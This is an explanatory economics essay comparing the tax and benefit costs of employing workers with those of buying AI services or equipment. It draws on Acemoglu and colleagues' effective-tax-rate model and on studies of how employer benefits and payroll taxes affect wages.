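Most firms that use AI pay a monthly subscription for each user or a charge based on usage, rather than buying the computers that run it. These payments are ordinary business expenses, like electricity or legal fees, and the firm deducts them as it incurs them. A firm generally has to spread the deduction only if it pays several years in advance.

The table compares four ways for a profitable company to spend $60,000, with a 7 percent discount rate and no sales tax.

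| Spending of $60,000 | Employer payroll tax | Deduction | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $4,590 | As paid | $51,026 |
| AI subscription or usage charges | None | As incurred | $47,400 |
| Equipment with expensing | None | First year | $47,400 |
| Equipment on the five-year schedule | None | Over six tax years | $48,789 |

After tax, the AI service costs $3,626 less than the salary, entirely because of payroll tax. Depreciation rules don't directly affect the difference. A customer could deduct a software subscription immediately even from 2005 to 2007, when there was no bonus depreciation.

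Some states charge sales tax on software subscriptions, but no state charges it on wages. If a state taxed AI services at 7.65 percent, an employer would pay as much sales tax on an AI bill as payroll tax on a salary of the same size. The employer would then have no tax reason to prefer the AI service, although the worker would still owe payroll and income tax on the salary.

The owner of a data centre claims the bonus depreciation, and that owner may be the AI developer or a cloud company that rents computing power to it. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* lists the 100 percent bonus among the federal tax incentives for data centres, though some members of Congress want to end it. The servers are five-year equipment and qualify for the full bonus. The building is not used to produce physical goods, so the new factory rule does not cover it and the owner must normally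 deduct its cost over 39 years.

Customers benefit only if the equipment owner's tax saving lowers the price of the service. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law reduced the annual cost of using corporate equipment by 2.5 percent, compared with the 40 percent bonus depreciation it replaced. If equipment makes up half of an AI provider's costs and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, its prices would fall by about 1.25 percent, or $750 on a $60,000 bill. A provider with few competitors might keep most of the saving, and one without taxable profits would have little to pass on for now.

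A firm can also buy servers and run an open-weight model, an AI model that its developer has published for others to use. The firm then owns the equipment and claims the bonus depreciation itself. With expensing, $60,000 spent on servers costs the same after tax as $60,000 of subscription fees, so the firm has little tax reason to choose one over the other.

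## The tax gap between workers and machines, measured

Payroll tax raises the cost of employing people, the health exclusion reduces the tax on part of their pay, and expensing reduces the tax on machines. Acemoglu and colleagues combined these rules into one effective tax rate for labour and another for equipment and software, which firms use to automate.

| | 2000 | 2010s | After the 2017 tax law |
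|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Equipment and software | About 20% | About 10% | About 5% |

The gap widened because the tax on machines fell. More generous depreciation accounts for about half of that fall.

The labour rate rises to 33.5 percent if it includes the public support that people lose when they work. The extra 8 points come from an estimate that each person out of work costs the government about $4,900 a year, or roughly 8 percent of average compensation. Losing that support discourages people from taking jobs, much as a tax would, but it is not part of an employer's costs.

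### What the machine rate measures

The labour rate is a share of everything an employer pays for a worker, while the machine rate is a share of only the machine's return, which is what it earns minus the value it loses through wear. The $100,000 machine in the earlier example must earn $22,000 a year, of which $15,000 covers wear and $7,000 is the return. A 5 percent tax on that return is $350, or 1.6 percent of the machine's total earnings.

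Large changes in the tax rate on machines have small effects on the cost of using them. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 tax law cut the rate on software that corporations buy off the shelf from 20.2 to 1.8 percent, but lowered the annual cost of using it by only 1.7 percent. The tax applies only to the return, which is a small part of the cost because software loses value so quickly.

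The 5 percent figure assumes full expensing, which Congress restored in 2025. The Congressional Research Service has estimated the effect of full expensing for corporations, assuming that they borrow about a third of the money they invest.

| Corporate investment | 2025 rules before the new law | After the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
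| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |

For businesses that do not pay corporate tax, such as partnerships, the rate on equipment fell from 8.2 to −2.9 percent, so the 5 percent figure is about right again, or slightly too high. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives today's rates as 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on equipment, but the labour figure relies on income tax data that end in 2017.

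### How benefits enter the labour rate

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the labour rate as:

[(income tax rate + payroll tax rate) × salary + (1 − *φ*) × benefits] / compensation

Compensation is salary plus benefits, and benefits here mean employer contributions to health insurance and pensions. The income tax rate is about 10 percent, the average for people below the 95th percentile of income, and the payroll tax rate is 15.3 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues set *φ*, the value workers place on a dollar of benefits, at 65 cents.

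If a worker receives $90 in salary and $10 in benefits, the tax on the salary is $22.77. The worker values the benefits at $6.50, so the other $3.50 counts as lost. The tax and the loss together make the labour rate 26.3 percent. This calculation does not treat the $10 itself as a tax. If it did, the rate would be 32.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center lists employers' contributions as part of the labour rate, so a reader could wrongly think that the 25.5 percent includes the whole cost of benefits.

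The assumed loss of 35 cents on the dollar adds about 3 points to the published rate, compared with a worker who values benefits in full. Compared with a worker paid entirely in cash, benefits make much less difference, because they also escape tax. With benefits at 10 percent of compensation, the formula gives these results:

| Value of $1 of benefits to the worker | Labour rate |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 22.8% |
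| $0.85 | 24.3% |
| $0.65 | 26.3% |
| $0.50 | 27.8% |
| No benefits, all cash | 25.3% |

If benefits make up a share *b* of compensation and workers value each dollar of benefits at *φ* dollars, the labour rate is 0.253 × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *φ*) × *b*, which simplifies to 0.253 + *b* × (0.747 − *φ*). Benefits widen the tax gap between workers and machines if workers value them at less than about 75 cents on the dollar, and narrow it if they value them at more.

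Acemoglu and colleagues assume 65 cents, which is not far below this threshold. They base that value on three studies of insurance, one of workers' compensation and two of health coverage, but also apply it to pension contributions. Workers may well value those contributions more highly because they keep the money. In the March 2026 cost figures, private employers spent $3.62 an hour on insurance and $1.57 on retirement. If workers valued the insurance at 65 cents on the dollar and the retirement contributions in full, the average would be about 76 cents, and benefits would very slightly narrow the gap.

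The threshold also changes if the formula uses a worker's marginal tax rate, the rate on the last dollar earned. The formula's 10 percent income tax rate is an average over the whole salary, including the part that the standard deduction shields from tax. When an employer replaces some wages with a health premium, the worker gives up the most heavily taxed part of the salary. A worker in the 22 percent bracket keeps about 65 cents of each dollar the employer spends on a raise, so benefits widen the gap for that worker only if they are worth less than that per dollar spent. In the 12 percent bracket, the threshold is about 75 cents, close to the threshold based on average rates.

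In the earlier example of a $100,000 job, moving $10,000 of the budget into a premium saved $3,465 in tax. If the worker values the premium at 65 cents on the dollar, it is worth $3,500 less to them than it costs, which nearly cancels the tax saving. With average rates, the formula gives a tax saving of only $2,530, so the premium appears to widen the gap by $970. An average rate is suitable for measuring the total tax that disappears when a firm automates a job, but the effect of adding a benefit to the job depends on the marginal rate.

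### Why the last task automated brings little gain

Acemoglu and colleagues then built a model to find out whether the gap causes too much automation. In the model, production consists of many tasks, ranked by how much of an advantage machines have over people. Firms automate tasks in that order, starting where machines have the greatest advantage, until they reach the point where a machine and a worker cost the same.

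Near that point, automation saves a firm very little. Suppose a worker does a task for $100, including taxes, and a machine does it for $98. The firm automates and saves $2. The government loses more than $20 of tax on the worker's pay and collects only a little on the machine. The worker may also have to take a worse job. If labour were taxed less, the worker would be cheaper than the machine and would keep the task.

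The model looks for the tax rates that would leave households best off while raising the revenue the government needs. For capital, the economists' term for machines, software and buildings used in production, the best rate *T* satisfies:

*T* / (1 − *T*) = *M* / *E*

For labour, it satisfies:

*T* / (1 − *T*) = *M* / *E* − *W*

Here *E* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage increase in the capital or labour people supply when they keep 1 percent more of what it earns. *M* reflects how badly the government needs revenue and is about 0.236. Acemoglu and colleagues set *E* at 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labour. These values alone would make the two tax rates similar.

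The term *W*, about 0.115, lowers the rate on labour because the model assumes that too few people have jobs even without taxes. Workers who lose a job earn less for years afterwards, by 5 to 25 percent in most estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues use 15 percent to measure how much better the job was than the worker's alternatives. The best rates are then 18.22 percent for labour and 26.65 percent for capital. Without *W*, and with *M* unchanged, the formula would give 25.2 percent for labour, almost exactly the actual rate. The case for a lower tax on labour, unlike the case for a higher tax on capital, therefore depends heavily on the estimate of what workers lose with their jobs.

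| | Tax system of the 2010s | Best tax rates | Automation tax only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour rate | 25.50% | 18.22% | 25.50% |
| Capital rate | 10.00% | 26.65% | 10.00% |
| Automation tax | None | None | 10.15% |
| Change in employment | | +4.02% | +1.14% |
| Labour's share of national income | 56.00% | 56.78% | 57.93% |
| Change in output after depreciation | | +0.44% | −0.10% |
| Gain to households, as a share of consumption | | 0.38% | 0.09% |

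An automation tax is unnecessary when other taxes are set at their best rates, because firms already face the right costs. It helps only if Congress cannot change those other taxes. The version in the last column would apply only to tasks where people still have a considerable advantage, and a firm would automate one of these tasks only if a machine cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. Output would barely fall, because machines would have saved little on the tasks that stay with workers.

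If Congress could also change the capital rate, but not the labour rate, the optimal policy in the model would lower the capital rate to 8.39 percent and raise the automation tax to 12.9 percent. Cheaper machines help workers when firms use them in tasks that are already automated, since more output from those tasks raises demand for the work that people still do.

Acemoglu and colleagues also used the model to compare past tax cuts with alternatives. They estimate that cutting the tax rate on capital from 20 to 10 percent raised employment by about 1 percent and cost the government $162,851 for each additional job. Spending the same amount on a lower labour tax would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 a job.

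The gains in the table assume a starting capital tax rate of 10 percent, as in the 2010s, and today's rates are further from the best ones. But the results are sensitive to the model's details. In a draft from March 2020, Acemoglu and colleagues put the best rates at 9 percent for labour and 22 percent for capital, and the gain in employment at 6.5 percent. When they presented the study at a conference, the economist Olivier Blanchard regretted that it had so little direct evidence that taxes affect automation. The employment figures come from the model rather than from observations of firms.

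### How readily capital responds to tax

Eric Zwick, one of two economists whose comments appeared with the study, considered 0.65 an unusually low elasticity for capital. He pointed to research on the first round of bonus depreciation that found values between 6 and 14. The other, Robert Hall, considered any value below 1 extremely low, because wealthy people supply most capital and a typical household's saving is a poor guide to theirs. He suggested that the best tax rate on capital would be around 10 percent if the elasticity were infinite.

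In the model, with labour taxed at 25.5 percent and capital at 10 percent, the tax system favours capital as long as the elasticity is below about 2.8. With capital taxed at 5 percent, the threshold is about 5.9. An elasticity in Zwick's range would therefore reverse the conclusion, while a value of 1 or 2 would only shrink the gains.

Acemoglu replied that firms may respond strongly to the price of capital while households' total saving responds much less, and that total saving is what matters for a permanent tax. Studies of wealth taxes in Europe found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. One of them, from Denmark, implies long-run values of about 0.6 to 1.9, depending on savers' wealth and the return they earn. The values of 6 to 14 come from a temporary tax break, which encourages firms to make planned purchases sooner. The wealth tax studies are closer to measuring the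 elasticity used in the model, and all their estimates fall below 2.8.

Lawrence Katz, the other commentator, was more concerned that capital can leave the country. He thought this could push the elasticity above 1, and that workers might respond to taxes less than the model assumes. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their wealth tax evidence comes from small, open economies and so should already include capital flight. But owners generally owe a wealth tax wherever their money is invested, so this evidence is of little help in predicting whether a company would build its next factory or data centre abroad to avoid a tax on machines.

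Zwick and Katz also questioned why the model includes a flaw in the labour market that keeps employment too low, but no comparable flaw in the capital market that keeps investment too low, such as the difficulty small firms have in borrowing. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a capital-market flaw of the same size, the gains from moving to the best tax rates fell by about half.

### Who would owe an automation tax

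The 10.15 percent automation tax would require the government to know what each machine does. Katz pointed out that tax authorities can distinguish buildings from equipment and software, but one program may help workers while another in the same category replaces them. Even a correct classification might become outdated. Driverless trucks could at first replace long-haul drivers while saving little money, then lower transport costs so much that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. In industries that compete with foreign producers, firms may need modest savings from automation to keep their remaining workers. Katz cited research from France in which automation raised employment in those industries but not in others.

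Firms would also have a strong reason to relabel their purchases. Zwick gave the example of bonus depreciation, which created a business of advising companies on how to reclassify parts of new buildings as shorter-lived assets that qualify for the bonus. An automation tax would offer many more opportunities to do this, because it would depend on how a firm uses an asset as well as what the asset is.

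Acemoglu accepted that how an automation tax would work in practice needed more thought. If it proved unworkable, he said, Congress could still reduce the tax advantages of capital and cut payroll tax. The difficulty of taxing automation is therefore a weak argument against the estimates of the tax gap.

### Is expensing neutral?

Michel objects in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that firms already deduct all wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct the cost of machines the same way is equal treatment and not a subsidy. Watson makes the same argument for the Tax Foundation in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*.

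They are right about the corporate tax. If a firm pays $50,000 for work that brings in $50,000, it has no taxable profit, so the corporate tax does not affect the decision to hire. With expensing, the tax also does not affect the decision to buy a machine with shareholders' money, as in the earlier example of a machine that brings in $107,000.

People who call expensing a tax break compare it with an income tax under which a firm would deduct a machine's price only as the machine wore out. The effective rate at the firm would then equal the 21 percent corporate rate, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and expensing lowers it to zero. Even under that income tax, the firm would deduct wages right away, because it uses the work as it pays for it.

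Michel would keep the rate at zero for machines that earn only a normal return, because people save out of wages that have already been taxed, and taxing the normal return in effect taxes those wages again. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that economists derive a zero rate from special assumptions, such as an extremely elastic supply of capital or a government that can build up large savings. This part of the dispute over neutrality depends on how elastic the supply of capital is. Expensing can make the corporate tax neutral between wages and machines even when the best tax on capital is above zero.

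Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the corporate tax rate from the taxes that companies actually paid. Expensing lowers a firm's taxes soon after a purchase but raises them later, so Zwick worried that this method makes the tax on capital look too low. Michel goes further and attributes the low figure largely to this error. The Tax Foundation likewise warns that corporate tax payments may look low for a few years after the 2025 law because of the change in timing.

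The objection is partly valid for the 10 percent estimate, but it cannot explain the 5 percent one. With full expensing, the corporate rate no longer affects the effective rate on equity-financed machines. A higher corporate rate lowers the effective rate on debt-financed machines because it makes the interest deduction more valuable. The Congressional Research Service uses the statutory 21 percent rate, accounts for timing by valuing future taxes in today's money, and still finds an effective rate of only 3.3 percent for corporate equipment.

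Michel's own comparison uses rates that include unusually profitable investments. The top federal rate on wages is 40.8 percent, and corporate profits paid out to shareholders are taxed at about 40 percent at most, counting both the company's tax and the shareholder's. Michel also cites average effective rates of roughly 25 to 35 percent on investment, compared with a Treasury estimate of 17 percent on labour. These figures are compatible with a rate near 5 percent on a machine that just breaks even. For businesses that do not pay corporate tax, the Tax Foundation quotes an estimate of 12.6 percent on an investment that just breaks even and 20.5 percent on average.

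The lower, marginal figure is more useful for predicting automation, because a tax that takes a fifth of the profit rarely stops a firm from buying a highly profitable machine. The average figure is better for judging whether owners of capital pay their share, which is a large part of Michel's concern.

### What the firm sees

Michel argues that the employer's payroll tax is the only large difference left in a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. Acemoglu and colleagues count the whole gap between what the employer pays and what the worker receives. Splitting the 26.3 percent rate from the earlier example into its parts shows how much the two approaches differ.

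| Part of the labour rate | Share of compensation | Added to the employer's wage bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax | 6.9% | Yes |
| Worker's payroll tax | 6.9% | No |
| Worker's income tax | 9.0% | No |
| Benefit spending that the worker does not value | 3.5% | No |

A manager who compares a salary with the price of a machine sees an added tax only on the salary. The machine bears no net corporate tax if the firm expenses it and buys it with its own money. The tax gap at the firm is then about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 20 between the published rates. About two-thirds of the gap that Acemoglu and colleagues measure therefore comes from taxes and losses that fall on the worker, offset slightly by taxes on investors.

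The worker's taxes can still affect automation, but only through wages. If high taxes lead some people to work less, employers have to offer higher pay to fill jobs, which makes machines more attractive. The labour tax causes automation this way in the model, so it would have little effect if people worked about the same amount whatever the tax. Michel agrees that payroll tax changes workers' behaviour but denies that it penalises firms for employing people, because economists generally assume that workers bear most of it through lower pay. If they do, even the 7-point gap at the firm overstates how much payroll tax raises the cost of labour.

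Michel leaves out one tax advantage of machines, the firm's deduction for interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on software at 7.8 percent when a corporation uses shareholders' money and −23.3 percent when it borrows. For the $100,000 machine, borrowing the full price at 7 percent lowered the required earnings from $22,000 to $20,530 a year. That saving of 6.7 percent is nearly as large as the 7.65 percent that payroll tax adds to a wage. But corporations typically borrow only a third of the price, which saves about 2 percent, so for most firms payroll tax remains the larger difference.

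## Who ends up paying for benefits

Workers who want a benefit will accept lower wages to get it, so the employer can recover some or all of what it spends. A benefit that costs $5 an hour may therefore raise the total cost of a worker by less than $5 an hour. Firms usually recover the money by giving smaller raises or offering new staff less than they otherwise would, and rarely by cutting anyone's pay.

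The economist Lawrence Summers set out the theory in a 1989 article, *Some Simple Economics of Mandated Benefits*. He considered a law that makes employers provide a benefit such as health insurance. If workers value the benefit as much as it costs, wages fall by that amount and employers have no reason to hire fewer people. If workers value it at less than its cost, the difference acts like a tax on employment.

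### How far wages fall

Gruber and Krueger (1991), in *The Incidence of Mandated Employer-Provided Insurance*, put the argument into symbols. The number of workers that employers want depends on *w* + *C*, the hourly wage plus the hourly cost of the benefit. The number of people who want the jobs depends on *w* + *φC*, where *φ* is again the value workers place on each dollar of benefits. When a small new benefit is added, the share of its cost that comes out of wages is:

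(*D* + *φS*) / (*D* + *S*)

Here *D* is the percentage by which employers cut employment when labour costs rise by 1 percent, and *S* is the percentage by which the supply of workers grows when pay rises by 1 percent. The rest of the cost, *S*(1 − *φ*)/(*D* + *S*), makes the worker more expensive to the firm.

If *φ* is 1, wages fall by the full cost regardless of *D* and *S*. If *φ* is 0, the benefit has the same effect as a payroll tax that gives the worker nothing in return, and wages fall by *D*/(*D* + *S*) of the cost. When workers can easily move to other states or industries, *S* is large and wages fall by a share of the cost close to *φ*.

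Suppose a job pays $30 an hour, the employer adds a benefit that costs $5, and *D* and *S* are both 0.5. The table leaves out taxes.

| | Wage | Employer's hourly cost | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers value the benefit at $5 | $25.00 | $30.00 | None |
| Workers value it at $3 | $26.00 | $31.00 | −1.7% |
| Workers place no value on it | $27.50 | $32.50 | −4.2% |
| The wage cannot fall | $30.00 | $35.00 | −8.3% |

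Workers in the third row don't want the benefit, but they pay for half of it through lower wages because many of them would rather accept that than give up the job.

The tax exclusion makes it easier for lower wages to offset the full cost of health insurance. A worker in the 22 percent bracket keeps only about 65 cents of each dollar the employer spends on a raise, so $5 spent on a raise gives the worker about $3.27. If the worker values the coverage at that much or more, the wage can fall by enough to pay for a $5 premium without leaving the worker worse off.

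The offset also depends on whether people need a job to get the benefit. If a government gives everyone the same health coverage and finances it with a payroll tax, people have no reason to accept lower wages for the coverage, because they get it whether or not they work. Gruber and Krueger point out that the supply of workers then does not increase, so the payroll tax raises labour costs more than an employer mandate for the same coverage would.

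### Workers' compensation and maternity coverage

Most early studies did not find that workers with better benefits earned less. Many found the opposite, because productive workers tend to receive both higher wages and better benefits. To get around this problem, economists looked for cases in which a law or an insurance rate changed the cost of a benefit for reasons unrelated to the workers' productivity.

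Gruber and Krueger studied workers' compensation insurance because its price varied widely in dangerous jobs. In 1987 it came to 3 percent of payroll for truck drivers in Indiana and 25 percent in Montana, where it had been 8 percent in 1978. They compared the wage growth of truck drivers, carpenters, plumbers, petrol station staff and non-professional hospital workers between states where rates rose a lot and states where rates rose little.

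They estimated that about 86 percent of the increase in insurance costs came out of wages. A second dataset, based on employers' reports, gave the same figure for four of the five occupations and 56 percent for a wider group of ten industries. The first estimate fell to 20 percent when they assumed that a high-wage state pays more by the same proportion in all five jobs. They had good reason to reject that assumption, since a strong union may win both high pay and generous injury benefits in one trade and not in another. But the standard error on the employers' data implies that the share coming out of wages could be anywhere from about 30 to 140 percent.

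Where insurance costs rose, employment fell slightly, by about 0.11 percent for each cost increase equal to 1 percent of payroll. That estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a fall of 1.4 percent to a rise of 1.2 percent. The wage results are therefore much better evidence of an offset than the employment results.

In *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, Gruber (1994) studied a benefit that raised the cost of employing one group of workers. Until the mid-1970s, many health plans excluded childbirth or paid only a small fixed sum for it. Between 1975 and 1979, 23 states required insurers to cover it like comparable illnesses, and a federal law imposed the same requirement nationwide in October 1978. For a woman in her twenties with family coverage, adding maternity benefits cost about $360 a year at 1978 prices, or 4.6 percent of average earnings.

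Gruber argues that adverse selection discouraged employers from offering this coverage on their own, even if women valued it at its cost. A firm that offered generous maternity coverage when its competitors did not would attract workers who planned to have children, and its premiums would rise. A law that applies to every firm removes that problem.

He compared Illinois, New Jersey and New York, which changed their laws in 1976 or at the start of 1977, with nearby states that did not.

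| Change in real hourly wages, 1974–75 to 1977–78 | States with new laws | Comparison states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married women aged 20 to 40 | −3.4% | +2.8% | −6.2 points |
| People over 40, and single men aged 20 to 40 | −1.1% | −0.3% | −0.8 points |

Subtracting the second difference from the first removes the effect of anything that hurt all workers in the three states and leaves a 5.4 percent fall in the wages of married women of childbearing age. The fall was 4.3 percent after Gruber adjusted for education, industry and other characteristics.

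He then estimated what the laws cost for each worker, including single women and married men whose plans might cover a wife. Wages fell by 109 to 214 percent of that cost, depending on how he treated working hours. Workers are unlikely to give up twice what a benefit costs, but the margin of error on the highest estimate includes 100 percent. For the federal law, which affected many more states, he estimated that wages fell by 59 to 90 percent of the cost.

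Total hours worked by married women barely changed, as the theory predicts for a benefit that workers value. Slightly fewer of them had jobs, but those who did worked about 5 percent longer. A premium costs the same however many hours someone works, so employers have a reason to prefer fewer people working longer hours.

### A payroll tax cut in Sweden

In both American studies, workers received something in return for lower wages. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) examined a tax change that did not change benefits. Swedish employers pay the whole payroll tax, normally about 31.4 percent of wages. The government cut the rate to 21.3 percent for workers aged 19 to 25 in July 2007, and to 15.5 percent for those up to 26 in January 2009.

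Employers paid less tax on a 26-year-old than on a 27-year-old, but wages showed no jump at the age limit, even five or six years later. In a competitive market, employers would have bid up the wages of 26-year-olds by the whole tax difference, because workers of the two ages can do much the same work. Employers instead kept the tax saving, which lowered the cost of young workers by about 12 percent relative to slightly older ones, and youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

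Saez and colleagues found the same pattern among new hires, whose pay employers could set from scratch, and among the best-paid fifth of workers, who earn far more than the minimum wages in union agreements. Therefore, neither slow adjustment of existing pay nor wage floors can explain the pattern.

The tax cut did raise workers' pay, but the gains were spread across each firm's staff. Saez and colleagues compared firms with many young employees to firms with a moderate share. The tax cut reduced average labour costs by 2.4 percent more at the firms with many young employees. At those firms, the pay of employees too old to qualify grew by 2.6 percent more than that of similar workers elsewhere. Saez and colleagues suggest that firms shared the money this way because paying colleagues differently by age would seem unfair. Unions may also have played a part. Collective agreements cover about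 90 percent of Swedish employees, so American firms might behave differently.

The average cost of a worker at these firms hardly changed in the end, but young workers became cheaper relative to older ones. The firms also increased their capital stock as they hired, so they did not simply replace machines with cheaper workers. Some of this growth probably came from the extra cash, since firms that had trouble borrowing appeared to expand most.

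### Benefits that workers connect with their contributions

The American and Swedish results are consistent if wages fall mainly when workers see what they are getting. Bozio, Breda and Grenet (2019), in *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Social Security Contributions?*, tested this idea on three French reforms that raised employers' contributions on earnings above a ceiling. They compared workers just above the ceiling with workers just below it. One reform gave workers larger pensions in return for the higher contributions, and their wages fell by about the full cost. The other two gave little or nothing extra, and after five or six years wages had fallen by only 6 and 21 percent of the cost.

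Bozio and colleagues collected 21 estimates from studies of several countries. Lower wages offset an average of 103 percent of employer contributions when the contributions were strongly linked to benefits, and 15 percent when the link was weak. Bozio, Breda and colleagues reached the same conclusion from six French reforms in the published version of the study, *Does Tax-Benefit Linkage Matter for the Incidence of Payroll Taxes?* (2025).

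A US employer's contribution to a worker's 401(k) is clearly linked to that worker's own benefit, since the worker can see the money in the account. The link is looser for Social Security, because pensions rise with taxed earnings but by a formula that few people know. Medicare tax has almost no such link, because paying more does not improve a worker's coverage. The French results suggest that lower wages offset 401(k) contributions most fully and Medicare tax least, although no study has compared the three directly.

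### When premiums rise

Most US employers that face higher health costs are paying more for a benefit they already provide, not adding a new one. Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?* that this makes a large difference. If a hospital raises its prices without improving care, the premium goes up but the insurance is worth no more to the worker. *φ* is therefore 0 for the increase, even if workers value the original coverage in full.

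Liberty Street Economics' *Are Rising Employee Health Insurance Costs Dampening Wage Growth?* (2026) describes a February 2026 survey of employers by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in its region. The employers' health insurance costs had risen by an average of more than 13 percent. Firms whose costs had risen had raised wages by 3.8 percent over the past year, and said they would have raised them by about 4.7 percent if insurance costs had stayed the same.

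These answers imply that employers offset part of the increase in health insurance costs by holding down wages. Private employers nationally spend about 10 percent as much on health insurance as on wages, so a 13 percent increase equals about 1.4 percent of wages. Reducing wage growth by 0.9 percentage points would recover roughly two-thirds of that. But the national average includes employers that offer no insurance, and firms that offer it spend more than the average, so the recovered share may be closer to half. The survey covers only New York and northern New Jersey, and managers may not know what wages they would have paid otherwise.

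Studies of hospital mergers disagree about whether wages fall when hospital prices rise. Brot and colleagues used tax records to follow employers whose local hospitals had merged and raised prices. These employers cut jobs, and their payrolls fell by about the same percentage as their number of workers, so average pay hardly changed. They note that Arnold and Whaley, who also studied mergers, found a large fall in hourly wages.

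### Where wages cannot adjust

Employers cannot offset the cost of benefits by lowering the pay of workers who already earn the minimum wage. Gruber and Krueger calculated that fewer than 20 percent of uninsured workers in 1988 earned within 60 cents of the federal minimum, and concluded that wages could adjust for most of the others. The coverage Congress was considering at the time would have cost about 55 cents an hour. Typical coverage now costs roughly $7.40 an hour for each covered worker. Where the minimum wage is $15, someone earning $20 could give up at most $5 an hour toward that cost, so the minimum would now limit wage cuts for many more people.

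Pay is also slow to fall. An employer can recover a small premium increase within a year by giving smaller raises, but a new $5 benefit equals a sixth of a $30 wage. If wages would otherwise grow by 3.5 percent a year, the employer would have to freeze pay for about four and a half years to recover the whole amount. Until then the worker costs more, and the employer may buy a machine instead.

Davis, in *Employer-Provided Health Insurance Costs and the Demand for Older Workers*, notes that employers' health costs rise with workers' age and peak between 55 and 64. A firm might spend $4 an hour insuring each younger worker and $9 insuring each older one, with equal numbers of both. If it lowers everyone's wage by the average of $6.50, it recovers the full cost of the plan, but each older worker costs it $2.50 an hour more than without the plan, and each younger worker $2.50 less. This gives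 the firm a new reason to replace its older workers, even though benefits have not raised its total labour costs.

Age discrimination law makes it risky for employers to lower older workers' pay to recover the cost of their benefits. Gruber expected similar obstacles to prevent employers from recovering maternity costs from women, yet women's wages fell. It is uncertain whether older workers' wages fall in the same way, and Davis found that few researchers had studied the question.

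### The part that affects automation

Suppose a machine could do the $30 job for $32 an hour. If the $5 benefit lowers the wage by $5 or $4, the worker costs $30 or $31 and the firm has no reason to buy the machine. If the wage falls by only $2.50, the worker costs $32.50 and the machine is cheaper.

A benefit makes machines more attractive unless wages fall to offset its cost. Some firms in the New York survey raised their prices or accepted lower profits when premiums went up. Customers or owners then bore the cost, but each worker was still more expensive, and a machine would have saved the firm just as much no matter who bore it.

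A firm that automates a job saves the worker's whole loaded cost, including any benefits the worker had paid for through lower wages, so the loaded cost is the right figure to compare with the cost of a machine. But if the employer did not provide benefits, the worker would not be cheaper by their full cost, because wages would be higher. In March 2026 private employers spent $8.57 an hour on insurance, retirement and legally required payments. If lower wages offset 80 percent of that, these benefits made the average worker only about $1.71 an hour more expensive.

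Even a small cost left with the employer can lead it to replace workers in jobs that machines do well. Brot and colleagues point out that labour demand is very elastic when capital can easily replace workers. Suppose *D* in the earlier example is 2 instead of 0.5, and workers place no value on the $5 benefit. The wage then falls by $4 instead of $2.50, so the employer's cost rises by only $1. But employment falls by 6.7 percent instead of 4.2 percent.

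## How a firm compares a worker with a machine

A machine is worth buying if it costs less per year than the labour it removes. Its cost includes the purchase price or usage charges, energy and maintenance, the time people spend supervising it, and the errors it makes. Labour costs count as savings only if the firm stops paying them.

The comparison is simplest per hour of work replaced. Let *m* be the machine's cost for that hour, *P* the cash pay the job would carry if it came without benefits, *B* the cost of the benefits, and *u* the share of *B* that the employer has not recovered through lower wages. The firm automates if:

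*m* < *P* + *uB*

If the job had no benefits, the firm would automate when *m* < *P*. Benefits therefore change the decision only when the machine costs more than *P* but less than *P* + *uB*.

Machines and people rarely work at the same speed. To account for this, Acemoglu and colleagues' model divides the price of the machine by how much of a task it completes in an hour, and the wage by how much a worker completes. A machine that rents for $90 an hour and does the work of two people costs $45 for each hour of labor it replaces.

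### An example from average costs

Wages, leave and bonuses averaged about $38.00 an hour in March 2026, and other benefits averaged about $8.60, for a total of $46.60.

| Share of the $8.60 recovered through lower wages | Worker's hourly cost without benefits | Machines for which benefits change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $38.00 | $38.00 to $46.60 |
| Half | $42.30 | $42.30 to $46.60 |
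| 80 percent | $44.90 | $44.90 to $46.60 |
| All | $46.60 | None |

The top of the range stays at the fully loaded cost, while the bottom rises because the job would pay a higher wage without benefits. A firm would buy a $30 machine and turn down a $50 one no matter how much it spent on benefits.

Payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare accounts for $2.78 of the $8.60. Leaving it out would narrow the widest range to about $5.80.

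Suppose a $200,000 machine could replace one average worker, who works 1,920 hours a year. As in the earlier example, the owner requires a 7 percent return and the machine loses 15 percent of its value each year.

| Yearly cost of the machine | |
|---|---|
| Capital | $44,000 |
| Energy and maintenance | $12,000 |
| Supervision, 300 hours at $46.60 | $13,980 |
| Errors | $10,000 |
| Total | $79,980 |

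The machine costs $41.66 for each hour of work it replaces. The worker costs about $89,500 a year, so the firm saves about $9,500 a year by automating. If benefits had not lowered wages at all, the same worker without benefits would cost about $73,000, and the firm would keep the worker. If lower wages had offset 80 percent of the cost of benefits, the worker would cost about $86,200 without them, and the firm would still buy the machine.

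About 200 more hours of supervision a year, or four hours a week, would eliminate the saving. The machine's yearly cost includes nearly $2,600 for the supervisor's benefits.

Machines often get cheaper, so benefits may affect when a firm automates more than whether it does. If the cost of doing a job by machine falls by 20 percent a year, it takes about 11 months to drop from $46.60 to $38.00. Benefits would then bring automation forward by about 11 months if wages had not adjusted, but by only about two months if lower wages had offset 80 percent of the cost of the benefits.

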